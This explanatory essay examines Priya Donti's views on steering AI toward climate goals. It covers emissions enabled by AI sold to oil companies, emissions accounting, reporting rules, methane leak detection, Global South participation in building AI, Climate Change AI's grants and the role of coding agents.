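The most hopeful estimate comes from economists at the Grantham Research Institute and the consultancy Systemiq. *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports that AI could cut emissions from power, transport and food by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Even the lower figure exceeds the Alpines' highest estimate of the harm. But the estimate assumes that AI is "effectively applied", and the economists compared it with the power consumption of data centres, not with extra oil. The Alpines modelled what happens when companies adopt AI for profit. Both results could be right, and the difference between them would then show how much steering AI matters, which is Donti's point.

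Brian Janous, a former colleague of Holly Alpine's who now develops data centres, told Axios that clean technology will win anyway, so people should concentrate on using AI to help it. Even if he is right, the carbon dioxide from oil burned in the meantime will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

### Who should count the emissions?

Companies usually report their emissions in three groups. Scope 1 covers emissions from what they burn themselves, Scope 2 those from the energy they buy, and Scope 3 those of their suppliers and customers. Donti told Roberts that technology companies and oil companies are both eager to call emissions Scope 3 and so outside their direct control. She would hold several companies responsible for the same emissions, saying "by all means double count it." Roussilhe and colleagues note that technology companies generally don't count projects like Microsoft's for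 ExxonMobil even in Scope 3.

Suppose a driver burns a barrel of oil, causing 0.43 tonnes of emissions. If the driver, ExxonMobil and Microsoft each record the full amount, their accounts add up to 1.29 tonnes. This triple counting would be a serious error in a national inventory, but it does no harm if the purpose is to show who could have prevented the emissions, since any of the three could have.

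Donti's rule is safe for emissions but not for savings. If three companies each claim the same avoided tonne and sell it as a carbon credit, buyers may release three tonnes when only one was avoided. A technology company that advertises the carbon its products save should also have to report the carbon they enable.

### Reporting rules and refusal

Donti wants governments to make reporting mandatory, but the rules she proposed to Roberts covered the energy and hardware behind AI, not its use by oil companies. Enabled emissions are harder to report, because someone has to estimate what a customer would have produced without the software. A more practical first step would be to disclose the contracts and any production gains the seller promised. Will Alpine told Axios that transparency has to come before regulation.

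She also wants governments to build climate goals into their ordinary AI strategies, including research funding and incentives, instead of treating climate as a separate cause. A government that funds a few AI-for-climate projects while its main AI programme helps every industry equally will mostly speed up the existing economy. She supports carbon prices too, but thinks policies for particular sectors can address obstacles that a general price misses. In the Alpines' model, a carbon fee reduced the added emissions but didn't eliminate them.

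Such policies needn't hold back AI. Ye and colleagues found that limiting warming to 2°C would make AI investment more profitable by reducing climate damage. They found that the best level of investment in 2100 would rise from 3.3 to 3.7 percent of economic output with modest growth, and from 5.1 to 12.7 percent with an industrial revolution.

Donti told Roberts that it is "very valid" to say some applications shouldn't go ahead, though she named no oil and gas contract that a company should refuse. Greenpeace, by contrast, wants cloud companies to stop selling AI for exploration or increased production and to wind down their existing contracts. *Google Says No More AI or Machine Learning for Upstream Industry*, an article in the oil industry journal JPT, reports that Google stopped building custom AI for exploration and production after Greenpeace's report. But one company's refusal does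 little if the customer can go to a competitor, which is a reason to prefer a rule that applies to all cloud companies.

Clara Vondrich of Public Citizen, a US consumer group, takes a harder line than Donti, saying that AI's promise as a climate tool is fading because technology companies sell it to the fossil fuel industry. Donti sees those sales as a reason to change how companies use AI, but doesn't think they make solar forecasts less useful.

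### The hard case of methane leaks

Donti counts detecting methane leaks as a climate benefit, even though the customer is often a gas company. Natural gas is mostly methane, which Greenpeace describes as roughly 86 times as powerful as carbon dioxide over 20 years. If the company stops a leak and sells the gas, burning each tonne releases only 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The repair would have to cause people to burn about 30 more tonnes of gas for each tonne saved to cancel the benefit over that period. Over a century the margin is smaller, because methane breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide, but the repair would still be worthwhile.

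The objection is that reducing leaks may also keep gas in use for longer. A company that can show it has few leaks will find it easier to win approval for a new pipeline or power plant, which may then run for decades. The 2019 survey that Donti co-wrote recommends using machine learning to find leaks, but warns that such projects must not prolong the transition to low-carbon electricity.

A ban on all AI sales to oil and gas companies would block leak detection tools along with drilling software. Greenpeace's narrower demand, which covers contracts that aid exploration or increase production, would still allow leak detection. But the same monitoring system can both find leaks and keep more gas flowing, so whoever enforces the rule would have to check how the customer uses the system as well as how it is described in the contract. Governments could also require companies to repair leaks whether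 or not the recovered gas pays for the work, so the climate benefit wouldn't depend on making gas more profitable.

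## Who does she think should shape AI for climate, and what does that mean for the Global South?

Besides limits on oil contracts for the companies that already build AI, Donti wants many more people to be able to build it, particularly in the Global South, the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Her interest in inequality came before her interest in computing. She grew up in Massachusetts and visited family in India, where, she told Masters of Scale, there could be a grand building and people begging on the same block. A high school biology class then taught her that climate change would be worst for people who were already badly off, and she decided to work on it.

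Poorer countries tend to depend more on farming, and therefore on the weather. People on islands and coasts face the worst flooding as the sea rises. Even when the same hazard hits two places, the richer one usually has better infrastructure to cope with it. Donti thinks AI could add to this inequality. She told the Mozilla Foundation that AI may concentrate power in the few institutions with the knowledge and resources to develop it.

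### Using AI and shaping it

Donti uses "democratizing AI" to mean giving more people the skills and tools to shape AI themselves, which she thinks is the only way to get tools that fit local needs. Others often use the term to mean letting more people use AI, but she objects that those people are still "just consumers" of something others designed.

One of her examples is that AI for India's energy systems needs a different design from AI for American ones. Her remarks to Ganguly suggest that this is because India is adding power from any available source to serve a large and growing population, whereas American and European grid operators already collect plenty of operating data. A model that relies on such data may be useless on a power line with few sensors. *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with buildings, where a model trained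 on American ones may work badly on Indian ones. Donti was a lead author of that report, written for the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts.

She also compares AI to insulin, which doesn't help people with diabetes who can't get it. Similarly, a forecasting method that works in Britain hasn't solved forecasting for countries that can't use it. This comparison supports wider access to AI but not her stronger claim, because people with diabetes need a supply of insulin, not a part in designing it. To support that claim, AI would have to be more like a crop variety, which must suit the local soil. Donti values access too, and told the Mozilla Foundation that AI could "democratize" information by giving more countries good weather forecasts and satellite estimates of pollution and crop yields.

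The better argument for the Global South helping to shape AI is that its problems may otherwise be overlooked, and access to other people's tools doesn't help if nobody has built one for the problem. Clutton-Brock and colleagues say that funders in rich countries often choose the projects meant to help poor ones, and tend to choose problems they can see. The researchers think locusts get too little attention. A swarm of 40 to 80 million can eat as much food as 35,000 people, and the 2020 outbreak affected 23 countries. Selina Wamucii, a Kenyan company, built Kuzi, a tool that combines weather, satellite and farming data to warn of outbreaks.

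### Who defines the problem

Donti wants AI engineers, climate specialists, social scientists, users and affected people to work together from the start. For a flood warning system, an engineer might choose the model with the lowest average error, while people beside the river might care more about getting the warning before dark. That preference is much harder to meet once the engineer has built the model. She told Resources that social scientists help a team understand whom to involve and how to audit the result. In her Climate Change AI profile, she advises newcomers to study the field they want to help and accept being told they are wrong.

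She also wants institutions to keep some expertise in house. If a ministry leaves all its AI work to technology companies or consultancies, those firms may set its direction. Clutton-Brock and colleagues add that the ministry may become dependent on a supplier's systems and pay high prices. Donti recommends a mix of internal and external staff. The internal staff wouldn't need to build everything, but would need to know enough to reject a bad bid or change suppliers.

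Clutton-Brock and colleagues make 48 recommendations to governments, several of which would change who makes decisions. They recommend that government task forces pay stipends to outside experts and civil society participants, which would help people from Indigenous communities and the Global South take part. They also say funders should send more money to poorer countries and let people there set priorities. They criticise well-funded research teams that use satellite images to study poorer countries or Indigenous lands, sometimes without a local expert. They also recommend that funders welcome well-tested negative results and ask applicants to compare their AI with a simple alternative.

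The report's own authorship illustrates the problem, since all seven authors worked at institutions in Europe or North America. However, they presented their main points to a workshop of 50 experts from a wider range of places.

### Research that starts from a use

*Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024), a position paper Donti co-wrote, distinguishes two ways of doing research. In methods-driven research, researchers try to improve general algorithms, mostly by raising scores on standard tests. In 2023, three of these tests and their datasets received 26,000 citations. Application-driven research starts from a real problem, and users help decide what counts as success.

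For example, mapping land cover from satellites and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification. But a land cover model has to use little enough computing power to run over huge areas, while an animal model may need to provide uncertainty estimates so that ecologists can use its counts in their own calculations. A standard accuracy score doesn't measure either of these things. According to the paper, a random forest, an older method that combines many simple decision trees, also beats highly regarded image models on many satellite problems.

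Its point about testing matters especially for the Global South. Researchers usually test a model on a random sample of data kept out of training. In map data, a test field may lie beside a training field and share its soil and weather, so the model can score much better than it would somewhere new. A crop model trained and tested in Kansas could wrongly appear ready for use in Kenya. Testing on whole regions kept out of training gives a more accurate estimate.

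Rolnick and colleagues say that the profession discourages applied work. Reviewers call it too narrow or too simple, and often object that somebody must already have tried a method that works so well. Applied researchers also publish less, because collecting data and getting a community's permission take time, and this counts against them in hiring. Yet their methods can be useful in other fields. Fourier neural operators, which researchers designed for the equations of fluid flow, now help predict the properties of materials. Such examples show that applied work can advance machine learning, but not how often it does so compared with general research.

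The paper largely sets aside who chooses the applications, as its authors acknowledge. That choice matters because software for finding oil is also application-driven. Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build on the paper and try to fill this gap. They propose that researchers first ask whether AI is the right tool, then work with the affected community, follow the field's ethical and legal rules, and test in stages. They reject a fixed checklist because it would miss local differences.

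### What the data leave out

When Resources asked Donti for something to read, she recommended Alice Mah's 2017 article "Environmental Justice in the Age of Big Data", which deals with the measurement of toxic releases. Donti takes it as a reminder to ask what a dataset systematically omits. An air pollution map based on monitors has no readings for places without them, and a careless reader may assume the air there is clean. Collecting more data from the existing monitors wouldn't fill that gap.

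Climate data come mostly from rich countries, according to Clutton-Brock and colleagues. Even where data exist, other people often can't use them. Donti gives the example of nonprofits that track wildlife by recording sound continuously in remote places. They may not have enough storage to share the recordings. Licences may also leave it unclear whether a company can use them or only a university. Climate Change AI catalogues such gaps so that people with the right skills can work on them.

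Sharing can make up for some missing data, as in Donti's suggestion that one part of Haryana borrow data from another. Clutton-Brock and colleagues go further and recommend pooling data between countries, because a combined dataset usually works much better than any of its parts. They say some uses of AI may not be feasible for some countries in the Global South without pooling. They want public data to be open by default, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy and security, and open data systems to respect the communities the data came from. But openness has a drawback for Donti's aims, because the organisations best able to use a free dataset are those that already have computers and staff.

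Roberts asked Donti in 2023 about the poor and often exploited workers behind AI. She called this a general concern, then linked it to the assumption that progress requires ever more data and larger models. That assumption suits Western organisations that can collect and store data from the whole internet, but it causes hidden harm to people, and climate researchers often don't have that much data. Rolnick and colleagues cite a Time article about OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic.

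Smaller datasets would reduce the amount of such work, but they wouldn't raise anyone's pay. Someone may still have to walk through Kenyan fields to record which crops grow there, and a climate project can underpay that person as easily as a technology company can. The grant or contract would have to require fair pay.

### What Climate Change AI has funded

Climate Change AI's grants are a small test of these ideas. Donti told the Mozilla Foundation that the programme assesses each proposal's implications for equity. Grants usually provide up to $150,000 for a year, and teams generally have to publish a dataset. In its first round, Climate Change AI (2022) awarded $1.8 million to 13 projects out of almost 200 proposals. By April 2026, it had awarded $4.9 million to 34 projects, with investigators in 26 countries. The 2026 round funded 12 of more than 400 proposals, or less than 3 percent,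 compared with about 7 percent in the first round.

Donti described two projects to EcoWatch in 2024. One works with Fiji's government to improve flood forecasting. The funding directory Granted AI lists a project called "Detecting Flooding in Fiji's Croplands", led by a University of Western Australia team. If this is the same project, it maps past floods rather than predicting future ones. The other project aims to find where Ghana's power grid loses electricity. Climate Change AI's 2024 announcement says researchers from the University of Washington and the company nLine planned to measure voltage at customers' connections and analyse the readings with machine learning. Donti gave EcoWatch no measured results for either project, and the Ghana announcement describes only plans.

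Seven of the 12 projects in the 2026 awards include an institution in the Global South, in countries including Kenya, India, Vanuatu, South Africa and Colombia. In six of those seven, the first institution named is based at least partly in a rich country. The exception is a project with three institutions, all Malagasy, that will collect data for solar forecasting and energy planning in Madagascar.

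The programme's rules may partly explain the pattern. Climate Change AI's *Call for Proposals* for 2024 required the lead investigator to work at a university in one of the OECD's 38 member countries, which are mostly wealthy. Partners elsewhere, such as in Ghana or Fiji, could receive any share of the money but could not lead the project. This is close to the distinction Donti draws between taking part and shaping. The Madagascar award suggests that the 2026 round was less strict.

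Donti also warned the Mozilla Foundation that those with the "biggest pockets" disproportionately drive priorities in AI for climate. Google DeepMind and the Global Methane Hub helped pay for the 2026 grants. Two of the 12 projects concern methane detection or measurement, and both list only institutions in rich countries. Their selection may reflect the quality of the proposals, but it also fits the kind of influence she describes. The programme depends on such funders, and Climate Change AI currently has no further rounds planned.

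The summer school reaches many more people. It takes students near the end of college as well as senior professionals, and Donti told EcoWatch that 10,000 people had registered for the 2023 session. Registrations show demand for training but don't measure how many people finished or went on to build anything.

### Is local development worth the cost?

Building a separate model for each place takes a lot of work. Open Climate Fix tried more than 500 versions of one type of model to get its improved demand forecasts for Britain. Clutton-Brock and colleagues warn that the patterns such a model learns don't always carry over to other countries. Another country could start from the British model, but it would still need its own data and people who can adapt the model.

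A shortage of skilled people may be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. Ten $150,000 grants in each of 100 countries, one per problem, would cost $150 million, about 0.02 percent of what the four big American technology companies were expected to spend on data centres in 2026. The grants wouldn't pay for sensors or years of maintenance. They would also require a thousand teams, and few people know both AI and a field such as farming or energy.

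Some tools also work well without local builders. The UN Satellite Centre uses AI to map floods from satellite images, and its reports have improved disaster response in Asia and Africa. Satellites photograph every country similarly, so one team can serve many places, though it still needs measurements on the ground to check the results. A power grid is different because much of the important information, such as which wire feeds which house, may not be in any database. Donti's case for local development is therefore stronger for grids than for flood maps. Clutton-Brock and colleagues recommend a similar compromise, in which countries pool data and training materials but adapt what differs locally.

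Joint design is also slow, and climate change is urgent. Rolnick and colleagues accept that each project's team needs considerable time to understand its users. Skipping that step can waste more time if nobody adopts the model, but they support this with examples rather than a comparison of similar projects with and without joint design.

People who gain a real say may also want something other than lower emissions. Hartman and colleagues cite research on water and sanitation in which a growing focus on climate pushed aside older goals of equity and universal access. India's wish for power from any source could favour coal. Donti told Ganguly that solar power with batteries is now often the cheapest way to add capacity, so expanding supply and cutting emissions often go together. When they don't, her commitment to local choice conflicts with her commitment to cutting emissions.

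### Do coding agents blur the line?

Another objection is that as general AI improves, it will make local development unnecessary. Hartman and colleagues discuss "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that methods using massive computation have historically outperformed those built on human expertise. They reply that very large models are hard to understand, and that tools relying on the same model all inherit its defects. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that local models will perform better. A stronger reply is that more computation can't make up for missing local measurements, such as voltage readings.

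Coding agents, which write and run software from plain-language instructions, challenge Donti's distinction between consumers and shapers more directly. An engineer at a Ghanaian utility who can't program can now describe a tool for finding power losses and have an agent write it. The engineer uses a finished product, the agent, but also decides what the new tool does. This fits Donti's belief that people are the experts in their own problems, and it makes local development cheaper.

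The engineer still needs the voltage readings and enough knowledge to spot a wrong answer. The agents tested on grid problems in 2026 completed only the easiest tasks, though stronger models have since appeared. The company behind the agent also controls its price and what it will do. Publicly released models could reduce dependence on that company, but Hartman and colleagues warn that people discussing "open" AI often ignore how few companies dominate the industry.

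If the agent writes an ordinary program that runs on the utility's own computers, the engineer can keep using the program and pay someone else to change it. But if every answer requires a new request to the company's model, the utility has to remain the company's customer, even if the tool fits Ghana's grid well.
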